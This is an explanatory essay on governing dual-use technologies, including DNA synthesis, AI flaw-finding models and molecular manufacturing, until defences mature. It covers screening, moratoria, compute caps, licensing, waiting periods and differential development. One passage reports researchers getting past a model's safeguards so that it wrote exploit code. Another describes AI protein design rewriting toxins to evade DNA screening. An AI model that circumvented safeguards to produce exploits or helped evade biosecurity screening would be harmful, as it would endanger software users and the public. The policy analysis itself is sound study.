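# Governing dangerous dual-use technologies until defences exist

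## What is the problem of the interim period?

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Nuclear physics led to power stations and to bombs, and the laboratory methods behind new vaccines can also help someone build a dangerous virus. Societies usually find ways to live with such technologies because protection catches up with the danger, sometimes after decades. The interim period begins when a harmful capability comes within somebody's reach and ends when protection against it is in wide use. Governments have to decide what to do in the meantime, which is difficult because restricting the technology holds back its benefits and may also hold back the protection. People have argued over versions of this problem for nuclear weapons, biotechnology and molecular manufacturing, and since 2025 mostly for the most capable AI models.

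How bad an interim period gets depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and cyberattacks, explains that the term comes from military studies, where it compares what an attacker and a defender must each invest to win. The comparison assumes that the defender does invest. If only the attacker invests, the attacker has the advantage whatever the technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly warns that better AI tools for cyber defence may not reach many organisations in time, because they struggle with even basic security.

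A defence is mature when it works widely enough to make the harm rare or bearable, so a vaccine still in storage does not count. The interim period therefore ends when a defence is deployed, which can be long after it is invented.

### DNA, software and molecular machines

Biologists can order DNA with any sequence they specify from companies that build it, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a project page of the US standards agency, says this has "dual-use potential" because it drives progress in biotechnology but someone could also misuse it to cause harm. Suppliers can already provide some protection by checking who the customer is and screening the order for dangerous sequences. In the United States this was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government told federally funded researchers to buy only from approved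 suppliers that screen. The rule takes effect in stages over 340 days, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper.

The rule leaves large gaps. It does not cover very short sequences or the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own. It also excludes buyers without federal money, a gap that only Congress can close, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Advocates of screening do not expect full coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that more than 80% of providers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. Screening also blocks only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, wants more money for vaccines and hospital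 preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in computer code. It gave the model first to about 50 partners so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The ability to find flaws is dual-use because defenders can patch the flaws they find and attackers can exploit them. A month later Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on this effort, described finding flaws as easy compared with fixing them. Some open-source maintainers had asked the company to slow its reports down because they needed more time to design patches. The update uses the phrase "interim period" for the time in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

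By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. That percentage is rough because well over half of the reports went out without an independent check and may include false alarms, and because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. It also overstates how well users are protected, since a flaw is counted as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anybody installs it. One of the flaws, in a security library called wolfSSL that runs on billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the library, but each device stays exposed until someone updates it.

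Deployment also takes labour. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. It also reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025.

The interim period has not begun for molecular manufacturing, which is still only a proposal. The idea, which the engineer Eric Drexler made famous in the 1980s, is to build products with atomic precision using machines the size of molecules. Such machines could make medicines and materials cheaply, and perhaps weapons too. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) already lists "atomically precise manufacturing" among the technologies that might one day give states strong reasons to attack one another.

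### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper is the usual starting point for the worst case, in which a technology destroys civilisation before people can develop a defence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided black balls so far more through luck than wise policy.

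His main illustration is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that anyone could make from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If bombs had been that easy to make, a ban on the research would have failed because the findings leaked or other countries continued the work, and a ban on glass would have come only after the first cities were destroyed.

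The hypothesis itself is more exact than the picture. If technological development continues, it holds, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
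- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" also has a threshold, which is the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

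He then sorts vulnerabilities by what goes wrong, and this largely settles whom a remedy has to restrain.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | Whom to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | "Easy nukes": the bomb of glass, metal and a battery | Individuals and small groups |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it | "Safe first strike": a nuclear attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | States |
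| Type-2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20 degrees | States that fail to regulate the polluters under their control |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated users go ahead by mistake | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment that destroys the planet | No particular group; users need better risk assessment |

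Type-1 risk depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it can destroy. Suppose that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation to end within a few years. He estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and over so wide a range, halving the number of people who would use it rarely changes the outcome.

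Type-2a vulnerabilities arise from the incentives of ordinary governments. Many strategists think the Cold War became more stable once both superpowers had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. A technology that made those submarines easy to track would have given each side a reason to fire first, and better policing at home would not have removed that reason. Some dangers call for restraint both within states and between them. If one malicious person can start a pandemic that kills billions, every state has to police its own territory, and a single state that refuses endangers all the others. Bostrom concludes that general protection would require much stronger global governance and, for Type-1, near-universal monitoring, but he leaves open whether the protection would justify the drawbacks.

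In his account, vulnerabilities open and close. One closes when technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the unacceptable damage. The interim period lasts longer, because a defence can be affordable for years before most people have it. For some technologies, possibly including nuclear weapons, protection may never arrive, which would make the vulnerability permanent.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

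The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected to an early version of the paper on empirical grounds. Many people in the technology world say that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking and the like, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms. He also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and heavy weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

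Two newer figures on cyberattacks do not settle Hanson's question because neither measures harm per attacker. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw being discovered*, cites Google's finding that exploitation of software flaws had grown by almost 100%. However, Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered.

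Hanson's objection weakens the claim that the slide has already begun. It is less damaging to the hypothesis, which concerns some future capability, because one discovery could create an "easy nukes" situation with no rising curve beforehand. Evidence about lone attackers also has no bearing on Type-2a, where states do the damage. Hanson's other worry is harder to answer. Lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law, and it is difficult to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that government might cause. He suggests studying the policy world's poor response to extreme nanotechnology scenarios.

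In a later comment, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković (2024) objects to the urn metaphor because technologies build on one another rather than emerging at random. He argues that researchers could therefore map which capabilities lie ahead, and which of them are dangerous, before anyone reaches them. He also asks who would belong to the apocalyptic residual and why. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises many of its members, in which case heavy surveillance could produce more of the people it is supposed to catch. The evidence for this is thin (his central example is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel), and he admits that a full map of technology is far off. Still, a government needs to know which capability it fears, and in whose hands, before it can decide whether to watch laboratories or negotiate with rivals.

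### How risk adds up over time

The length of the interim period matters as much as the danger in any one year. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year and that a mature defence is ten years away. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, so the total risk is about 18%.

Now a government brings in a restriction that halves the yearly risk to 1%. The restriction also slows work on the defence, which takes 20 years instead of ten. The chance of getting through is 0.99 to the power of 20, again about 0.82, and the total risk is still about 18%. In general, with a yearly risk *p* over *T* years,

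total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

and when *p* is small the result depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *T*. A restriction that delays defences as much as it lowers the danger gains nothing overall. It does move the danger later, which Bostrom thinks many people would prefer in any case, but society also goes without some of the technology's benefits for twice as long.

If the same restriction delays the defence by three years, the total risk falls to about 12%; if it delays the defence by twenty, the total rises to about 26%. Having the defence ready in five years with no restriction brings the total to just under 10%, as does halving the yearly risk without delaying the defence. If the vulnerability is permanent, even a 1% yearly risk adds up to about 63% over a century, so a partial restriction only postpones the catastrophe.

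In practice, the yearly risk changes over time. Dangerous capabilities tend to get cheaper, which raises the risk in the later years of a long interim period, while partial defences lower it. The risk also depends on what happens abroad, since a pathogen or a piece of malicious code can come from a country with no restrictions. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe (2021) name a world government, a dominant power and very robust cooperation between states as possible forms of effective global governance, without choosing between them. Current proposals for applying restrictions across borders fall into three similar types. A world federation is a government above the states, with its own power to make and enforce law on a limited list of matters. A leading-state coalition is a group of technologically advanced states that coordinate restrictions among themselves and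 deny the technology to others. A world security pact is an agreement among states, including rivals, to accept limits on a technology and joint action against breaches, without a government above them.

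## Which restrictions are proposed, and what does each one buy?

The table lists six kinds of restriction that come up repeatedly in these debates, from strictest to mildest, judged by how much each forbids. This ranking is a poor guide to how long each would delay the danger, because a ban that many states evade may delay it less than a modest rule that everybody keeps.

| Restriction | What it restricts | Who enforces it | Time it buys | How it leaks |
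|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | All work on a technology or line of research | All states, through inspections | Unlimited, if it holds | Secret programmes |
| Fixed-term moratorium | Some or all of the work, for months or years | Governments, funders or the developers themselves | At most the length of the term | Related work continues |
| Cap on scale | Work above a measurable quantity | Inspectors or regulators | Until better methods reach the danger below the cap | More efficient methods |
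| Licence before release | Sale or publication | A national agency | The length of each review, or longer if the agency refuses | Use inside the company; foreign products |
| Waiting period | Some uses of a new product for a set number of days | An agency or auditor | Roughly the wait, repeated with each generation | Work continues with the previous version |
| Export control | Transfer to foreigners | A trade ministry | As long as foreigners lack an equivalent | Smuggling; foreign equivalents |

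### Giving the technology up

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for relinquishment in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could keep spreading. He also thought these technologies were harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which require mined and refined uranium or plutonium, because anyone can copy an idea.

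Joy considered defences, rejected them, and concluded that people should limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Drexler had suggested a shield against runaway molecular machines that would work like an immune system for the living world. Joy answered that the shield might attack the living world itself. He expected defences against engineered germs and robots to be about as dangerous as the threats, and he did not expect the defences to be ready in time. If he was right, nobody can plan for an end to the interim period for these technologies.

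Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made alone and without conditions. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy, so developing them would have created new threats to the country itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the decision into a treaty. Joy admitted that his three technologies would be harder to police, because companies were pursuing them for profit and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and scientists willing to blow the whistle even if they suffered greatly for it.

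Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, accepts that these technologies are dangerous but opposes banning them completely. He argues that states have never managed to prohibit nuclear or biological technology completely because they also want it for energy, medicine and defence. A complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would hold back vaccines, antibiotics and detectors for the same diseases. After the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes, so countries that kept their word still needed protection. Hughes adds that epidemics also occur naturally, and that over several decades giving up biotechnology might be riskier than continuing. He favours international agencies that can inspect laboratories and enforce rules.

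Hughes wrongly writes that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. It rejected and left the talks on a draft verification protocol that year, but it stayed in the Convention. The episode still supports his wider point that states resist inspection of their laboratories.

Joy's precedent supports his case less than he wanted. The Convention forbids weapons but allows research on pathogens for protective and other peaceful purposes, so states gave up one use of biology and kept the technology. Joy did not want to stop all genetic engineering either (he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing), but he never worked out where to draw the line. He also expected molecular assemblers too soon. He considered the breakthrough "quite likely within the next 20 years", and 26 years later they are still a proposal.

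The nearest current equivalent is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. Critics also object to where this bill draws the line between banned and permitted systems. A November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* was headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

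### Moratoria and caps

Biologists tried a moratorium in 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked laboratories to postpone certain experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Few laboratories could do such experiments at the time, and some of the researchers who asked for the pause had to observe it themselves. In March 2023, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies did not pause.

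A company can also pause one part of its work. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived two or three days later, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the model understates the effect a little. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because the company's other research continues. Lifland's group would prefer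 to pause all AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

A cap allows work up to a certain quantity, so inspectors need something they can measure, such as enriched uranium in the case of nuclear technology. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%. American officials estimated that the agreement as a whole lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

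For AI, the measurable quantity is the number of calculations that go into training a model. A government could set a compute threshold in law, and rival states could agree on one by treaty. Such a cap leaks as methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continues, a capability that today needs *k* times the permitted amount will fit under the cap after

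8 × log₂(*k*) months.

Under the cap, a capability that needs ten times the permitted computing power would arrive in about 27 months, and one that needs a hundred times the permitted amount would arrive in about 53. AI is now speeding up AI research. If better methods halved the computing power needed every four months, these delays would be half as long. The cap might also slow the improvement in methods, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments on the same chips. Lifland's group favours limiting those experiments directly, by capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

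### Permission before release

A licence lets development continue but requires government approval before the product reaches the public, as with new medicines. This leaves a large gap for AI, because a company can use a finished model in its own research long before it applies to sell it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure that rules out arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

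The United States has no such law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An article on the legal site Just Security points out that the order expressly avoids creating a compulsory licence, and that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

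In practice, companies have had less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Later in June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to government-approved customers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this at the administration's request and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only".

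The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which uses the administration's name for all AI, adds further voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these steps by itself holds back a model, although an auditor may find a reason to hold one back.

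### Screening orders for DNA

Biology has a comparable check at the point of sale. In 2005 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed building it into the machines that make DNA. According to Hughes's summary of the plan, every synthesiser would carry an electronic locator and block the synthesis of dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would sell only to approved laboratories and register each machine with an international authority.

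Suppliers and governments took up the narrower idea of screening orders. The supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is dangerous, a specialist reviews the order and asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. A group of large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to do this. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 for screening sequences of at least 200 base pairs (the letters of the genetic code), and in 2023 it set a goal of lowering that minimum to 50.

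Making screening compulsory took much longer. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, just after the rule took effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The government did not issue the replacement until November 2026, and its last stage takes effect in October 2027, more than two decades after Church's proposal. Research funding agencies enforce it as a condition of their grants.

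Church's plan would have covered the existing benchtop machines and privately funded buyers that the rule misses. A determined buyer could also join fragments that are too short to be screened, or split an order among several suppliers. AI can also help dangerous sequences evade screening. Wittmann and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used protein-design software to rewrite known toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins would probably still work. Screening software missed many of them. After its developers patched it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

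Nobody can say how many months screening DNA orders would delay an attack, because that depends on the attacker. Screening most hinders people who could use a dangerous sequence but not make one. It puts little burden on honest researchers, and vaccine developers can still order pathogen DNA once the supplier has checked who they are.

### Making new models wait

Amodei's most specific proposal is a legal waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make later models more capable. An agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. The ban would cover only capabilities work, so safety researchers could use the new model from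 the first day.

A rule that delays internal deployment needs a clear starting date to be enforceable. In the LessWrong forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a hash of each model version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies the exact contents of a file. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the set number of days had passed. Training would continue during the wait, because pausing it would tempt developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

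Lifland has estimated how much time the wait would gain, and so have Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

| Milestone | Delay from a long wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months, for a 60–90 day wait | About 2 weeks |
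| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months, for a 60–90 day wait | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | 37 days |

The later milestones slip by more than one waiting period because each new generation has to wait again. The total delay stays modest because researchers keep using the best model that has already cleared its wait, which is only slightly behind. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are also generous, since they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

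Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the shorter figure to pressure from investors and rivals, and notes that the company may lengthen it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50. His scathing piece *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) revises the 50 to 85. The comparison is fair as a measure of the time gained. But a company that waits alone gives its competitors those days to gain on it, whereas a law would hold back all the American companies at once.

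### The export order of 12 June

Hughes sees strict export limits in the leading countries as a way to gain time to write global rules before a technology spreads. The American order of June 2026 was an odd example, because it removed the product at home as well.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access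 for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

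The order therefore made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days and led to the repair of one weakness. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small. But if its comparison is right, attackers lost very little, because other models could do the same work. Defenders lost more, because the partners who used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws went without it for two weeks, until the government approved access for some American organisations on 26 June. Foreign partners waited longer.

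It also gave other companies a reason to cooperate. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after its rival's models disappeared from the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two cases as evidence that the executive order had in effect created an involuntary licensing system. Anthropic itself promised the government earlier access to its models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

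### The case against restricting

Some critics reject the whole approach. Adam Thierer (2023) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that calls for a pause are largely futile because many states would never agree to one. He thought a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, and put more trust in continuous communication among governments, developers and professional bodies. No government has yet imposed a general pause on AI, so his prediction has held up so far. His objection is strongest against relinquishment and long moratoria, which fail if one capable state refuses. But a country can wait 60 days without foreign agreement if its lead is longer than that.

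Competition with China is the most influential objection in Washington. RANE warns that limits on the release and export of American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies win foreign customers. In early November 2026, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they do not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). By then his administration had already forced one company to withdraw its models and persuaded another to limit a release. In June, the Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* had described this as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

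Other critics fear that officials would misuse the power to refuse permission. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which may begin with safety and end with control over what a model may say. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, sees the danger coming from the companies. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they bind (Axios reported the remark in December 2026, in *AI leaders beg*). A published procedure with a right of appeal would reduce the risk of officials extracting concessions. It would do less to prevent regulatory capture, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

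Hughes answers the general complaint that regulation stifles invention by pointing out that most innovation in the 20th century came from large academic, corporate and military laboratories that already worked under regulation. This is reassuring about safety rules and licences, but less relevant to a ban or a cap, which would stop some of the research itself.

Restrictions can also delay defences, some far more than others. Relinquishment would stop vaccine researchers as well as weapon-makers, and the order of 12 June took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to repair software. DNA screening lets vaccine researchers proceed after a check, and Amodei's waiting period exempts safety work. These narrower measures can lower the yearly risk without lengthening the interim period as much as broader ones would.

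## Can defences be brought forward?

Slowing a dangerous technology only gains time, which is worth little unless somebody uses it to build defences. Several writers have therefore proposed that governments speed up work on defences while delaying the means of attack. Eric Drexler worked out an early version of this proposal for molecular manufacturing.

### Sealed laboratories and active shields

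In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined assemblers, programmable machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He feared that such a self-copying machine, or replicator, could escape or be released and then multiply like a germ. He thought a defence was possible but expected it to come later. A dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The defence would also need parts that only assemblers can make, so nobody could build it until dangerous replicators were already possible. Designing it in advance would help, but a period of danger would remain.

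He proposed containment during that time. The public would get "limited assemblers", which make only approved products and cannot copy themselves without limit. Researchers would get sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors, a diamond shell and a small demolition charge would surround the working space, and any attempt to break in would set off the charge and destroy the contents. Only information could leave, so an engineer could safely build even a voracious replicator inside. The public would review a design before limited assemblers produced it.

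Engineers in these laboratories would also develop "active shields", the automated defences against replicators that Joy later rejected as too dangerous. Some teams would design attackers and others shields, until a shield could reliably defeat the attackers.

Drexler insisted that the builders of shields had to be ahead of everyone else. He expected containment to delay imitators but not to stop them all. Once rivals had replicators, a lag of a single day could be fatal, so he did not trust a balance of power. If the builders kept their lead, a shield would only have to beat what attackers could put together in secret, not weapons backed by half a continent. A comfortable lead would also let the builders be careful, whereas people who think they are losing a race may panic. He opposed national bans on research because they would let a more repressive state take the lead, but he wanted "selective,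 intelligently targeted delay". In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), he and two co-authors wrote that the chief purpose of regulation must be "to buy time" for protective systems.

Drexler's evidence that shields can work is weak. It consists mostly of analogies with immune systems, police forces and armies, which often succeed because they fight on home ground. He admits that they also often fail. A species can survive a plague that kills a third of its members, but a shield for civilisation has to do much better than that. The plan also gives overwhelming power to whoever leads, and Drexler asks his readers to "pretend for the moment" that the leaders are the good guys. He later suggests open institutions with checks and balances, and even a role for the Soviet Union.

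### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom generalised the idea in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, and called it differential technological development. He argued that societies should slow down technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speed up those that lower it, especially defences against other technologies. Even if people will eventually invent everything possible, the order still matters. A vaccine that is ready before an engineered virus appears can save people who would die before a later one arrived. Bostrom also pointed out that an advance which helps attack and defence equally does not improve security unless a responsible country gets it first.

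Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a closely related idea called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He favours defences that work without a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software, because he thinks an authority strong enough to suppress dangerous technology would itself be dangerous.

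Buterin's sequel, *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), contains a fallback in case defences don't keep up with AI. He would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would cut the computing power available worldwide by 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a control chip into industrial AI hardware, which would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. Each permission would cover every machine in the world, so the signatories could not switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. He thinks even a year's delay could be very valuable, because people prepare much faster in an emergency.

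The chips would have to be in most of the world's AI hardware before the emergency, which means agreeing on them years in advance. The cut would also hurt defenders, who use the same hardware to find and repair software flaws. A cut therefore makes more sense against a danger from AI itself than against attacks that AI tools could help stop.

### A head start for software defenders

A tool that finds flaws in code is close to Bostrom's neutral case, since it helps whoever runs it. Giving it to defenders first is a way to favour defence. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, starting with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many rivals to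 have similar models within six to 12 months, so it hoped to give defenders roughly that much of a head start.

The partners found flaws quickly. By late May the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That total comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher. Anthropic itself found another 5,500 flaws in open-source software by October.

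These are counts of discoveries, and some experts doubt that they mean much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that the company had not released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims, and he denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, attackers could already do much of the same work, and the head start was smaller than it seemed. But Mythos was clearly ahead at carrying out complete attacks. It was the first model to do so on both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute was using at the time.

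A flaw does the least harm if it is found before anyone depends on the product. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had been reviewing it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK that researchers found with Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and halved HAWK's key strength. Key strength is an exponent. At a strength of 128 bits, for example, an attacker needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, and at 64 bits about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

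HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No bank or browser had to change anything, because none used it yet. If the discovery had come ten years later, the repair could have taken years.

### From a discovered flaw to a protected user

For software already in use, most of the work comes after a flaw is discovered. Anthropic's figures for open-source projects on 2 November 2026 show that few flaws get through the whole process.

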